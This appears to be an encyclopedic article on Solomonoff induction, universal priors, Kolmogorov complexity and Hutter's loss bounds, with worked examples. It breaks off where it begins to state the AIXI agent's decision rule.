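# Solomonoff induction and whether a universal prior always wins in decision problems

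## What the universal prior is and how a predictor uses it (1964 to 1971)

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of observations will continue. It takes every hypothesis that a computer program can express, gives each a starting weight that shrinks as the program gets longer, and averages the hypotheses' forecasts, shifting weight towards those that forecast well as data come in. The starting weights make up a universal prior. Because this prior includes every computable hypothesis, it raises the question of whether anyone can beat a reasoner who starts from it, and at which tasks. The answer for guessing the next symbol may differ from the answer for betting games, or for settings where the reasoner's choices alter what comes next.

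On the common Bayesian view, a prior expresses assumptions that the reasoner cannot justify absolutely. Similarly, the "no free lunch" results in machine learning show that a learning algorithm succeeds in some circumstances because its built-in assumptions suit them, and fails in others. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, considers whether Solomonoff's method overturns either view and concludes that it does not. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, accept the same theorems but are far more hopeful, and hold that Solomonoff has arguably solved the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference.

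### Predicting a sequence from weighted hypotheses

A predictor receives a sequence of bits one at a time and, after each bit, assigns a probability that the next one is 1. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that classification, regression and questions about tomorrow's weather or the colour of the next raven can all take this form, with the string so far representing the past and decisions depending on how the string continues.

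A measure assigns to every finite binary string x the probability that the sequence begins with x. The empty string has probability 1, and the probabilities of the two continuations of x add up to the probability of x, so μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x). For example, a fair coin corresponds to the measure that gives every string of n bits the probability 2^−n. The probability that the next bit is 1, given x, is μ(1 | x) = μ(x1)/μ(x). Here μ is the source, the measure that generates the data and that the predictor does not know. A source may be deterministic, in which case it puts all its probability on one infinite sequence.

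Not knowing μ, a Bayesian predictor draws up a finite or countable list of candidate measures ν, gives each a positive weight w(ν) so that the weights add up to at most one, and forms the mixture

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν)·ν(x).

After seeing the bits x, the predictor assigns probability ξ(x1)/ξ(x) to the next bit being 1. It can reach the same forecasts by updating the hypotheses' weights with Bayes' rule. After each bit, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the bit, then divides by the probability the whole mixture assigned to it.

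Suppose a predictor considers three hypotheses about a binary sequence: it is all ones, it comes from a biased coin that lands 1 three times in four, or it comes from a fair coin. If "all ones" gets half the weight and each coin gets a quarter, the mixture assigns probability 0.81 to a 1 before any data. Now suppose the first four bits are 1111.

| Hypothesis | Weight before | Probability of 1111 | Product | Weight after |
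|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | 0.500 | 1.0000 | 0.5000 | 0.841 |
| Biased coin (3/4) | 0.250 | 0.3164 | 0.0791 | 0.133 |
| Fair coin | 0.250 | 0.0625 | 0.0156 | 0.026 |

The products add up to 0.5947, which is ξ(1111), and dividing each product by that total gives the last column. The mixture now gives another 1 a probability of about 0.95. If the next symbol is a 0 instead, the weight of "all ones" drops permanently to zero, the biased coin's weight rises to 0.72 and the fair coin's to 0.28, and the probability that the following symbol is a 1 falls to 0.68.

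### Dominance, log loss and regret

The mixture has one property on which the later guarantees rest. For every hypothesis ν on the list and every string x,

ξ(x) ≥ w(ν)·ν(x).

This inequality is called dominance. It holds because ξ(x) is a sum of nonnegative terms, one of which is w(ν)·ν(x). In the example, ξ(1111) is 0.5947, and it could not have fallen below 0.5, because "all ones" alone contributes that much. In his 2003 paper *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter derives error and loss bounds for the mixture and remarks that dominance is all he needs, except in one proof. Dominance holds for every hypothesis with a positive weight, whatever the data.

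Turning dominance into a statement about performance requires a score. The usual one is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that occurred. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is one bit if that probability was 1/2, two bits if it was 1/4, and infinite if it was zero. The total log loss of a measure ν over a string x is −log ν(x), because the conditional probabilities of the bits multiply to ν(x).

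A predictor's regret is its loss minus the loss of another specified predictor on the same data. The mixture's regret against ν is −log ξ(x) + log ν(x), and dominance means this is at most −log w(ν) for every string x of any length. On 1111, the mixture in the example has lost 0.75 bits and "all ones" has lost nothing, so the regret is 0.75 bits, below the bound of 1. When the 0 arrives, the loss of "all ones" becomes infinite. The biased coin is now the best of the three, with a loss of 3.66 bits compared with the mixture's 5.18. The mixture's regret against it is 1.52 bits, below the bound of 2 for a weight of one quarter.

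The inequality can be read in two ways, which give "beating" the mixture different meanings. In the first, the hypotheses are theories about how nature produces the data, and the guarantee applies if the true source is on the list. Hutter calls this a very weak assumption once the list includes all computable measures, because he holds that valid physical theories can be computed to any desired precision. Sterkenburg finds that stance hard to evaluate. In the second reading, which he also sets out, each measure is a rival forecaster, the mixture pools their forecasts, and the regret bound limits how far any rival can get ahead. This reading requires no assumption about nature. If the list contains every forecasting rule that a computer can run, it contains every rule that a human competitor could use. The guarantee concerns accumulated loss, however, and Sterkenburg points out that a mixture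 cannot in general also guarantee that its forecasts converge to the right answers on every sequence where some rival's do.

### Coin flips fed to a universal machine

There are only countably many programs, so a mixture over all computable measures exists, at least in theory. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) considered several models of induction, and according to Sterkenburg one of them was this mixture. The better-known model defines the prior probability of a string using the lengths of the inputs that make a machine print it. Solomonoff's treatment was largely informal, and he acknowledged in the abstract that it presented few rigorous results. In 1970 and 1971, Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov in Moscow, supplied the precise version described below.

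A monotone machine is a computer that reads its input from left to right and writes its output the same way, never taking back a bit it has written. It is universal if, given a suitable header, it can imitate any other monotone machine. Now toss a fair coin for every input bit. Call an input string p a minimal program for x if the machine, fed p, prints something that starts with x, and no shorter beginning of p would have been enough. The coin produces a particular p with probability 2^−|p|, where |p| is the length of p in bits, so the chance that the output starts with x is

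M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|, summed over all minimal programs p for x.

This is Solomonoff's universal mixture. Short programs contribute most of the sum. If 60 bits of input are enough to make the machine print zeros forever, then M gives a string of a million zeros a probability of at least 2^−60, whereas the fair-coin measure gives it 2^−1,000,000. A typical string of a million coin tosses has no such short program, so its probability under M is tiny.

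M is not quite a measure, however, because some programs stop printing. For example, a toy machine (far from universal) might print zeros forever if its first input bit is 0, and ones forever if its input starts with 11. If its input starts with 10, it prints a single 1 and then keeps running without printing anything more. The chance that its output starts with 1 is 1/2, but the chance is 1/4 for 11 and zero for 10. The missing 1/4 is the chance that it prints only a single 1. A function ν that can lose probability in this way, so that ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x), is called a semimeasure.

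No algorithm can remove all the silent programs, because none can tell in general whether a program that has printed nothing for a long while will print again. Sterkenburg explains this long-known obstacle with functions on the whole numbers. Suppose that a program could list all the computable functions that return an answer on every input, f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Then the function g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would be computable and would return an answer on every input, yet it would differ from every function on the list, which is a contradiction. The contradiction disappears if the list can include functions that run for ever on some inputs, since fₙ(n) may then have no value to add 1 to. A program can list all the functions in this larger class. Levin did the same for probabilities, enlarging the class until a program could enumerate it.

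The members of the enlarged class are computable from below. For each such ν there is a program that, given x and a number of steps s, returns an estimate of ν(x) that never decreases as s grows and approaches ν(x) in the limit. For M, the program runs all inputs of up to s bits for s steps each and adds 2 to the power of minus the input's length for each minimal program for x it finds. The total rises towards M(x), but nobody can tell how far it still has to go, because a short program that has not yet printed x may still do so. Forecasts are harder to approximate than the probabilities because they are ratios of two such totals, which can move in either direction as the totals grow, and nobody can compute them exactly.

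Some later writers interpret the missing probability as the chance that the observer dies. Sterkenburg regards it as mainly a formal necessity, required for the class to contain its own universal member. Solomonoff also described how to rescale M into a proper measure, but the rescaled version is no longer computable from below.

### Levin's mixture

Zvonkin and Levin give the central theorem in their 1970 survey, *The Complexity of Finite Objects and the Development of the Concepts*. The class of semimeasures computable from below has a universal member R, meaning that for every Q in the class there is a constant C such that C·R(x) ≥ Q(x) for all x. To prove this, let Q be the output distribution of machine i in the enumeration when it is fed with coin flips, and let R be that of the universal machine. The universal machine first reads a header that encodes i and then behaves as machine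 i. Every input that makes machine i print x therefore makes the universal machine print x when the header precedes it. Coin flips produce a header of length h with probability 2^(−h), so the inequality holds with C = 2^h. Zvonkin and Levin add that no computable measure is universal among the computable measures, which is one of their reasons for introducing the wider class. Levin (2010), *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory*, is the English translation of his January 1971 dissertation, written under Kolmogorov's direction.

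One can also build a universal semimeasure directly as a Bayesian mixture, by listing all semimeasures computable from below and averaging them with positive weights. For every universal machine, some computable choice of weights reproduces its M exactly, and every mixture with computable weights is the M of some universal machine. The theorems therefore hold whether one pictures random programs or weighted probabilistic hypotheses. The mixture form, ξ, is more convenient because its weights are explicit. Hutter uses w(ν) = 2^−K(ν), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that computes ν. These programs are self-delimiting, meaning the machine can tell where each one ends, which keeps the sum of the weights from exceeding one.

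Zvonkin and Levin also worked out that after n zeros in a row, the probability R assigns to a 1 is, for most n, roughly of the order of 1/n. They caution that someone who knows the sun has risen every day for 10,000 years should not conclude that it has a 1 in 3,650,000 chance of failing to rise tomorrow. That figure would be right only if the person knew nothing else about the sun.

Because shorter programs get more weight, many authors present the construction as a formal version of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, combined with Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the facts. Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains why the prior predicts well. The same class of semimeasures results if the input bits follow another computable measure, provided it gives no single infinite sequence positive probability, but the simple link between probability and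 program length is then lost. Good prediction follows from dominance, which holds under either description. Hutter, however, argues that 2^−K(ν) is the optimal choice of weights.

### Kolmogorov complexity and its constant

K applies to strings as well as hypotheses. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x. Solomonoff and Kolmogorov arrived at it separately, as did Gregory Chaitin a little later. Solomonoff's papers attracted little notice until Kolmogorov began to refer to them in 1968, according to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*.

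K depends on the machine, and the invariance theorem limits how much. Let U be a universal machine built to read a header followed by a program, and let V be any other machine. Then there is a constant c, which depends on V and not on x, such that

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every string x.

The proof again uses a header, placing the code for V in front of V's shortest program for x. In Zvonkin and Levin's coding, a machine whose number has n bits needs a header of 2n + 2 bits, so we can calculate c once we have chosen the two machines. If both machines are universal in this sense, the inequality holds in both directions, so the complexities they define differ by at most a constant.

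Agreement up to a constant still leaves room for large differences between universal machines. For any two fixed machines, the difference in complexity per bit shrinks to zero as the string grows. But for a fixed string, the difference can be arbitrarily large depending on which machines are chosen, because someone can design a universal machine that prints any given string, even one that looks patternless, in response to a single input bit. Similarly, the probabilities assigned by two versions of M stay within a constant factor of each other on all strings, but that factor may be extremely large, and Sterkenburg notes that their forecasts need not converge to each other on every sequence. Whether some machines are more natural than others is disputed.

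Complexity and probability are closely related but not equivalent. If the shortest program for x has length ℓ, it contributes 2^(−ℓ) to M(x), so a string with a short program cannot be improbable. In the other direction, Levin considered a variant of complexity, the length of the shortest program that can supply the bits of x in order on request. He proved that −log M(x) differs from this length by at most about twice the length's logarithm. It follows that a single infinite sequence has positive probability under a universal semimeasure exactly when it is computable.

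### Decisions that leave the data alone, and decisions that do not

People usually want a forecast to help them make a decision. In a decision problem, the reasoner picks an action at each step, a symbol arrives, and the action and symbol together determine a loss (or a reward, which is a loss with the sign reversed). A Bayesian reasoner picks the action with the lowest expected loss under its forecast. Hutter's example is a choice between an umbrella and sunglasses. The umbrella gives a loss of 0.1 on a sunny day and 0.3 on a rainy one, while the sunglasses give a loss of 0 in the sun and 1.0 in the rain. If the forecast probability of rain is p, the expected loss is 0.1 + 0.2p for the umbrella and p for the sunglasses, so the umbrella is better whenever p is above 1/8. To choose between them, the reasoner only needs to know whether p is above or below 1/8.

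The umbrella problem is passive because carrying an umbrella does not change the weather. The same symbols arrive whatever the reasoner does, so we can compare two reasoners by subtracting their losses on the same string. Regret as defined above presupposes such a shared string. Hutter states that his loss bounds require that actions not influence the environment, and that problems where they do belong to the study of acting agents.

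In an active problem, the agent's actions affect what comes next. For example, a commuter who chooses between two roads each morning sees the traffic only on the road taken. An agent's rule for choosing actions, its policy, therefore shapes the history it learns from, and two agents with different policies end up with different strings. Dominance still holds for whatever string occurs, so the commuter's forecasts for the familiar road may be excellent. But accurate forecasts for that road don't limit how much time the commuter loses by never trying the other one.

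## How few mistakes it makes when the source is computable (1978 to 2007)

When a reasoner's choices don't affect the data, dominance is enough to limit both the errors in its forecasts and the losses from its decisions. In *Complexity-Based Induction Systems*, Solomonoff (1978) first proved that if a computable measure generates the bits, the squared errors of his mixture's forecasts have a finite expected total, even over an infinite sequence. Between 2000 and 2007, Hutter extended this result to other classes of hypotheses, to alphabets of any finite size, and to decisions.

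### The convergence theorem and its proof

Suppose the source μ is one of the hypotheses in the mixture, with weight w(μ). At each step t, take the difference between the probabilities that μ and ξ give to each possible next symbol a, square it, and add up over the symbols:

s_t = Σ_a (μ(a | past) − ξ(a | past))².

Let S_n be the expected total of s_1 to s_n when μ generates the sequence. In the general form that Hutter gives in his 2003 paper on optimality, the theorem is

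S_n ≤ ln(1/w(μ)) for every n.

With weights of 2^−K(ν), the right-hand side is K(μ)·ln 2, or about 0.69 for each bit in the shortest program for μ. Solomonoff's binary version counts the squared error for only one of the two symbols, so its bound is half as large. *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2000) states this halved bound.

The proof starts from the regret bound that follows from dominance, ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ ln(1/w(μ)) for every string x. Since the bound holds for every string, the expected value of the left side over strings of length n drawn from μ is also at most ln(1/w(μ)). This expected value is the relative entropy D_n, which is the mixture's expected regret against the source under log loss.

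Next, the probability of a string is the product of the conditional probabilities of its symbols, so the logarithm splits into one term per step. D_n is therefore the expected total of the quantities

d_t = Σ_a μ(a | past)·ln(μ(a | past)/ξ(a | past)).

Finally, for any two probability distributions on a finite set, the sum of squared differences is never larger than the relative entropy, so s_t ≤ d_t. For instance, if the source gives the next bit probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 while the mixture gives 1/2 to each, the squared differences add up to 0.125 and the relative entropy is 0.131. Summing over the steps gives S_n ≤ D_n ≤ ln(1/w(μ)).

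The bound does not grow with n, so large errors must become rare. Take a binary source with a complexity of 100 bits, for which ln(1/w(μ)) is 69.3. A forecast that is off by 0.1 for one bit value is also off by 0.1 for the other, which adds 0.02 to the total. The expected number of steps with an error of at least 0.1 is at most about 3,500, however long the sequence. The bound also implies that the difference between the two forecasts goes to zero with probability one.

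Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, show that the total error is very unlikely to be much larger than the bound on its expected value. They measure each step's error by the Hellinger distance, the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the predicted and true probabilities. The expected total of these distances is again at most ln(1/w(μ)), and the probability that the actual total exceeds this bound by c or more is at most e^(−c/2). For c = 20, that limit is about 1 in 22,000.

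The finite bound on total error does not determine when the errors occur. A short program can print a billion zeros and then ones forever, and a predictor that has settled on zeros will be wrong when the ones begin. In a note on an error in the literature, Hutter (2003, *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal A Priori Probability*) points out that a finite total does not imply that the expected squared error falls faster than 1/t, because the error need not fall steadily.

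### From forecasts to mistakes

For a deterministic source, the proof is short. Let p_t be the probability that the mixture gives to the symbol that arrives at step t. Since 1 − p is never more than −ln p, the sum of the shortfalls 1 − p_t is at most the mixture's total log loss, which by dominance is at most ln(1/w(μ)). Hutter (2007) uses this proof in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* and adds that long-range forecasts succeed too. The mixture's probability for the sequence so far can only fall, but it never falls below w(μ), so it converges to a positive limit. The probability of any further stretch of the true sequence, however long, therefore approaches 1 as the observed past grows.

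If the predictor always guesses the bit to which it assigns the higher probability, each wrong guess means it gave the correct bit a probability of at most 1/2, which adds at least one bit of log loss. For a deterministic source of 100 bits, the total log loss is at most 100 bits, so the predictor makes at most 100 mistakes on the whole infinite sequence. No deterministic method can guarantee fewer for a class that contains 2^100 sequences, each with a different first 100 bits, because one of those sequences differs from the method's guess at every one of the first 100 steps.

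With a noisy source, even a predictor that knows μ makes mistakes for ever, so it is the sensible benchmark for the mixture. Each predictor chooses the symbol it considers likelier, so if the source's probability for a 1 hovers around 1/2, the two may keep choosing differently even though their forecasts converge. In his 2003 paper, Hutter handles this by measuring how much choosing the less likely symbol raises the chance of a mistake. Suppose μ favours one symbol by a margin of x while the mixture favours the other. The mixture's choice raises the chance of a mistake by x, but its squared error at that step must be at least x²/2. Its total expected squared error is finite, so it can make only a limited number of such choices at large margins, though those at ever smaller margins can continue indefinitely.

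Let E_ξ and E_μ be the expected numbers of mistakes that the mixture's predictor and the informed predictor make in n steps. Adding up the costs gives E_ξ − E_μ ≤ √(2·Q·S_n), where Q is the expected number of steps at which the mixture's predictor makes a choice that is not optimal. Whenever the two predictors choose differently, at least one is wrong, so Q is at most E_ξ + E_μ. Substituting this and solving for the difference yields

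0 ≤ E_ξ − E_μ ≤ S_n + √(4·E_μ·S_n + S_n²) ≤ 2·S_n + 2·√(E_μ·S_n).

Suppose a source computes a bit at each step but flips it with probability 0.1, and the whole measure, including the noise, has a complexity of 100 bits. The informed predictor is wrong one time in ten. Substituting 69.3 for S_n gives the following limits.

| Predictions | Informed predictor's expected mistakes | Extra mistakes, at most | Extra mistakes per prediction, at most |
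|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 250 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 5,335 | 0.005 |

In the long run, the table overestimates the extra mistakes for this source. The source always favours one bit by a wide margin, so the mixture can choose the wrong bit only when its forecast is off by more than 0.4. The convergence theorem limits how often that happens. If μ's probabilities stay at least ε away from 1/2, Hutter bounds the extra mistakes by ln(1/w(μ))/ε², which is about 433 here for any number of predictions.

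The square root is unavoidable for sources whose probabilities are close to 1/2 when the past does not reveal which bit is more likely next. Hutter's example is a class of 2^n sources, one for each string of n bits. At each step, each source produces the corresponding bit of its string with probability ½(1 + ε). With equal weights, the mixture reduces to a fair coin for all n steps, because earlier bits give no information about which bit is more likely next. If the source favours 1 at every step, a predictor that breaks ties by always predicting 0 makes exactly as many extra mistakes as the sharper of the two bounds allows. Every other deterministic predictor makes at least half that many extra mistakes on some source in the class.

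### Bounds for any limited loss

Mistakes are one kind of loss. The umbrella problem has another, in which the four combinations of action and weather have different costs. Hutter (2001), in *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction*, proved a bound for binary sequences that covers any losses between 0 and 1. The proof does not require the table of losses to stay the same, so a wrong forecast may cost more on some days than on others, and the cost may even depend on the history. The 2003 paper states the bound for any finite alphabet. If L_ξ and L_μ are the expected total losses over n steps of the reasoners who minimise expected loss under ξ and under μ, then

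0 ≤ L_ξ − L_μ ≤ D_n + √(4·L_μ·D_n + D_n²) ≤ 2·D_n + 2·√(L_μ·D_n), with D_n ≤ ln(1/w(μ)).

The mixture's total loss stays finite if the informed reasoner's does, and the ratio of the two losses approaches 1 if the informed reasoner's loss grows without limit. When μ generates the data, the informed reasoner has the lowest expected loss, so no rival can have an expected loss lower than the mixture's by more than this amount.

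The 2007 paper gives a neater bound: √L_ξ exceeds √L_μ by at most √(2·ln(1/w(μ))). For a source of 100 bits, this limit is 11.8. When the losses are large, the bound allows about 1.4 times as much excess as the 2003 bound, but the inequality behind it also implies that the expected losses at individual steps converge, not only their averages.

All of these bounds compare the mixture with the best predictor for one source. Hutter also proves a result about the whole class, that the mixture's predictor is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other predictor does at least as well under every source and strictly better under at least one. This is because a predictor's expected loss under ξ is the weighted average of its expected losses under the separate sources, and the mixture's predictor minimises that average by definition. A predictor that did better under one source and no worse under the others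 would have a lower average, which is impossible.

Other predictors can still do better than the mixture under some sources. Under the mixture's weights, a predictor that accepts one extra unit of loss under a 90-bit source can reduce its loss by up to 1,024 units under a 100-bit source. A forecaster who specialises in complicated sources may therefore beat the mixture on them with little extra loss elsewhere. Every mixture with positive weights is Pareto-optimal, and Hutter calls the property a minimal demand.

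### Games of chance

In a game of chance, a player stakes money each round, chooses an action, sees the outcome and receives a payment. Profit is a loss with the sign reversed, so the loss bound applies after rescaling. Let p be the informed player's average expected profit per round, and let R be the difference between the largest and smallest possible profit in one round. Hutter draws two conclusions:

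- The mixture player's average profit falls short of p by an amount of order 1/√n, so it approaches the best possible average.
- If p is positive, the mixture player's expected profit is positive once the number of rounds exceeds (2R/p)²·ln(1/w(μ)).

His example uses two six-sided dice. The first has two black faces and four white ones, and the second has four black and two white. The dealer picks a die each round by a fixed rule, such as taking the first die whenever the corresponding digit of π is 7. The player stakes $3 on a colour and receives $5 if it comes up. A player who knows the rule bets on the colour with four faces on the chosen die, wins two rounds in three on average and makes an expected profit of a third of a dollar per round.

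A player who knows the probabilities can still lose money, however. Hutter showed this in 2000 with the same game. A player who guesses each colour at random with its true probability is right only five times in nine and loses 22 cents a round on average. To minimise expected loss, a player also needs a rule for choosing bets from the probabilities.

By the general formula, the mixture player is in profit after at most 900·ln 2·K(μ) rounds. A sharper version reduces the 900 to 330, which gives about 229 rounds for each bit in the source's description. Hutter says that a few thousand rounds are enough if the dealer's rule is not too complicated, which corresponds to 10 or 20 bits. For 100 bits, the limit is about 23,000 rounds. Before then, the bound allows an expected deficit of up to about $2,100, reached after some 5,100 rounds. After a million rounds, the expected profit averages at least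 28 cents a round, compared with 33 for the informed player. The calculation assumes that the player can always pay the stake.

Hutter attributes the long wait to noise. A player needs many rounds to extract each bit of the rule because the advantage is only a third of a dollar, while results vary by five dollars. Hutter offers this only as an intuitive explanation, and says its weakest part is treating the average profit as the strength of the signal.

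He also applies the result to the stock market. If prices follow a computable measure and some trading scheme is profitable under it, the scheme based on the mixture is also profitable in the long run, provided the trader is too small to move prices.

### What the bounds assume

The source must be in the class, or close to a member of it. The 2003 paper makes "close" precise. Suppose μ itself is not in the class, but a member μ̂ has weight w(μ̂), and the relative entropy between μ and μ̂ over the first n steps stays below a constant c for every n. Then

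D_n ≤ ln(1/w(μ̂)) + c,

and all the loss bounds hold with this larger value. Mixing a finite number of members in any proportions also gives a source that the theorems cover.

Requiring a constant c is strict, because discrepancies accumulate. Suppose a coin's chance of heads shifts above or below 1/2 from toss to toss, in an order that no program can compute. If the shift at toss t is 1/(4t), the relative entropy from a fair coin totals only about 0.21 over infinitely many tosses, so the bounds hardly change. If the shift is 0.1 at every toss, the total reaches 201 after 10,000 tosses and keeps growing, so no constant is large enough.

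A coin with a fixed bias that is not a computable number falls between these cases. No single computable bias stays close enough for ever, but n tosses reveal the bias only to within about 1/√n, and a description of about ½·log₂ n bits is that accurate. Hutter therefore finds that D_n grows like ½·ln n. The excess loss is then not capped at a fixed multiple of √n, but the excess per step still goes to zero.

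The loss must be bounded because the mixture M can overestimate the chance of a rare event by an ever larger factor. Hutter and Muchnik give the example of a source where a 1 has probability ½·n^(−3) at step n. After only zeros, M gives a 1 a probability of at least the order of 1/n². The difference between the two probabilities tends to zero, but their ratio grows at least in proportion to n. If a 1 at step n caused a loss of n³, the true expected loss without insurance would be ½ at every step, but M's estimate of it would grow without limit, so the player could pay far too much for insurance.

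All the proofs also assume that the predictor sees each symbol before it forecasts the next. If it sees each symbol d steps late, Hutter expects the bounds to hold with D_n multiplied by d, but he does not prove this. The actions must also leave the source unchanged, as they do in the umbrella problem.

### Convergence on individual random sequences

Convergence with probability one allows exceptions, as long as the source produces them with probability zero. The natural hope is that these exceptional sequences all look atypical for the source, as an endless run of heads does for a fair coin.

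Per Martin-Löf gave the standard definition of a typical sequence. A sequence is random for μ if it passes every test of randomness that a computer could carry out, including the law of large numbers. Levin showed that a sequence is random in this sense exactly when there is a constant c such that the universal mixture M satisfies M(x) ≤ c·μ(x) for every beginning x of the sequence. Together with dominance, this means that the total log losses of M and μ on a random sequence never differ by more than a constant. A sequence drawn from μ is random with probability one.

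A textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi stated that M's forecasts converge to the source's on every random sequence. In his 2003 note, Hutter found a gap in the proof. The proof relied on the ratio M(x)/μ(x) converging to a limit along such a sequence, but the definition of randomness only keeps the ratio below a constant. He offered a prize of 128 euros for a solution.

Hutter and Muchnik then showed that the statement fails for at least some universal mixtures. With a fair coin as the source, they construct a particular random sequence and a semimeasure ν, computable from below, such that M and the average ½(M + ν) cannot both converge to the right forecasts on that sequence. One or the other is off by more than a fixed amount at a fraction of steps that does not shrink to zero. The average is universal too, because it is always at least half of M, so at least one universal mixture fails.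 The failing mixture's total log loss can stay close to the coin's while its forecasts remain wrong, because its gains and losses relative to the coin keep cancelling.

Hutter and Muchnik left open whether every universal mixture fails to converge on some random sequence. They also built a mixture, W, that converges on all random sequences of every computable source. W includes only semimeasures that are nearly measures, so it is not universal.

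The exceptions are harmless to a reasoner who wants a low expected loss, because their combined probability is zero. But they show that even if a sequence passes every computable test of randomness, a universal predictor's forecasts may not converge on it. The limit on log-loss regret still holds, since it applies to every sequence.

### Learning a rule for part of the sequence

The convergence theorem requires a computable source for the whole sequence, but people often need to predict only part of one. Suppose every even bit repeats the odd bit before it, while the odd bits are arbitrary. A child would soon predict the even bits, yet the whole sequence may have no computable source. Handwriting recognition has the same structure, with a sequence that alternates between images and labels. A simple rule may connect each label to its image even if no simple measure describes which images people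 will produce.

*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) proves that a universal predictor learns computable rules that predict only some of a sequence's bits, if it uses Solomonoff's mixture M rescaled to leave out the probability that the sequence stops. After the bits x, the rescaled mixture gives the next bit b the probability M(xb)/(M(x0) + M(x1)). Let f be a computable rule that, given the bits so far, either predicts the next bit or abstains. If all of f's predictions for a sequence are correct, the rescaled mixture's probability for the bits that f predicts approaches 1, whatever the other bits are.

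Without rescaling, this convergence can fail. Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence of doubled bits on which M's probability for the correct even bit repeatedly falls short of 1 by a fixed amount, because a large share of M's probability stays on programs that print nothing further. M's probability for the wrong bit still becomes negligible compared with its probability for the right one, so a predictor that picks the more likely bit eventually picks correctly.

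The proof for the rescaled version uses all the inputs that make the universal machine print the past followed by the wrong bit. A second machine can simulate the first, check the output against f, and halt as soon as the rule fails. These inputs thus act like programs that print one finite string and halt. The share of M's probability that comes from halting programs tends to zero along any infinite sequence, so the wrong bit's share does too. Lattimore and colleagues relied on an unpublished proof for the fact about halting programs, which four other mathematicians had communicated to them privately.

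Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) could not find a public version of that proof. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* gives a different argument that also yields rates. If a program of k bits can check the pattern, the squared error probabilities at the positions the pattern fixes have a finite sum. The upper bound on this sum grows exponentially with k, whereas it is proportional to k when the entire sequence is computable. When k is 100, the exponential bound is too large to give a practical idea of when the mistakes will end. It is unknown whether a bound polynomial in k holds for all patterns.

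The sum of the unsquared error probabilities need not be finite. For some patterns, Bauwens and Kuznetsov find arbitrarily long strings on which this sum reaches the order of log N/(log log N)², where N is the string's length. Classification is easier, in that the sum of the squares is at most of the order of k³·(log k)⁴ if a k-bit program computes the label within a fixed computable time limit.

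A predictor designed for the task can do even better. Hutter suggested in 2003 treating the images as given and mixing only over hypotheses about the labels, so that the original bounds apply for every possible series of images. Bauwens and Kuznetsov likewise note that a version of M that conditions on the inputs as they arrive keeps the plain total of the label errors below a constant.

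## From predicting to choosing actions (2000 to 2007)

The loss bounds do not cover the commuter who chooses between two roads, because the commuter's choices affect the data. In April 2000, Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* proposed an agent for such problems. Decision theory already specified how an agent should act when it knows the environment's probabilities. Hutter used Solomonoff's mixture in place of the unknown probabilities, and later named the resulting agent AIXI.

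### Actions, percepts and rewards

At each step t, the agent takes an action a_t, and the environment returns a percept e_t made up of an observation and a reward r_t between 0 and 1. The actions and percepts so far make up the history h, and a policy π picks the next action for every possible history. An environment ν gives the probability of each percept, given the history and the latest action. This probability can depend on everything that has happened, but not on future actions.

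The mixture now covers environments instead of sequences:

ξ(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t) = Σ w(ν)·ν(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t).

The double bar separates the percepts, to which the mixture assigns probabilities, from the actions, which it takes as given. For AIXI, the sum runs over all environments computable from below, with weights 2^−K(ν). One can also picture a universal machine that runs a program made of coin flips, reads the agent's actions as they arrive, and outputs percepts in response.

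The agent learns by updating weights, as a predictor does. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes the deterministic case, where updating means eliminating each program once its output contradicts the history. Dominance also carries over from prediction, whatever actions the agent takes.

### Discounting and the value of a policy

An agent that plans ahead has to weigh present rewards against later ones. A discount function does this by giving the reward at step t a weight γ_t, with a finite total over all steps. Let Γ_t be the sum of the weights from step t onwards. The value of policy π in environment ν, after a history h that ends just before step t, is

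V(π, ν | h) = (1/Γ_t)·E[γ_t·r_t + γ_{t+1}·r_{t+1} + …],

where E is the expected value when π acts in ν. Dividing by Γ_t turns the sum into a weighted average of future rewards, so the value always lies between 0 and 1. The optimal value V*(ν | h) is the highest that any policy can reach. Without "| h", both symbols refer to the value at the start. A fixed lifetime of m steps is the special case in which the first m rewards have equal weight and later ones have none.

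Maximizing the sum of rewards over an infinite future can fail even if the agent knows its environment perfectly. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) imagines a worker who earns k² days of holiday by working k days in a row, and who receives rewards only on holiday. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. The longer the worker's life, the longer it is worth working first, so a worker who expects to live forever keeps postponing the holiday and never receives any reward.

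An agent's effective horizon determines how far ahead it looks. Leike (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, defines this as the number of steps after which at most a chosen fraction of the remaining discount weight is left. If the fraction is one half, geometric discounting with γ_t = 0.99^t gives an effective horizon of 69 steps, both at the start and after a million steps. With weights of 1/t², the horizon is roughly t steps, so it grows as the agent ages. Hutter compares this growing horizon to that of people, who at age k seldom plan more than k years ahead. He considered the horizon the only significant arbitrary choice in the model, and expected the choice of universal machine to matter only slightly.

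### The AIXI rule

AIXI follows the policy with the highest value under the mixture ξ. For a lifetime of m steps, the rule for the next action is

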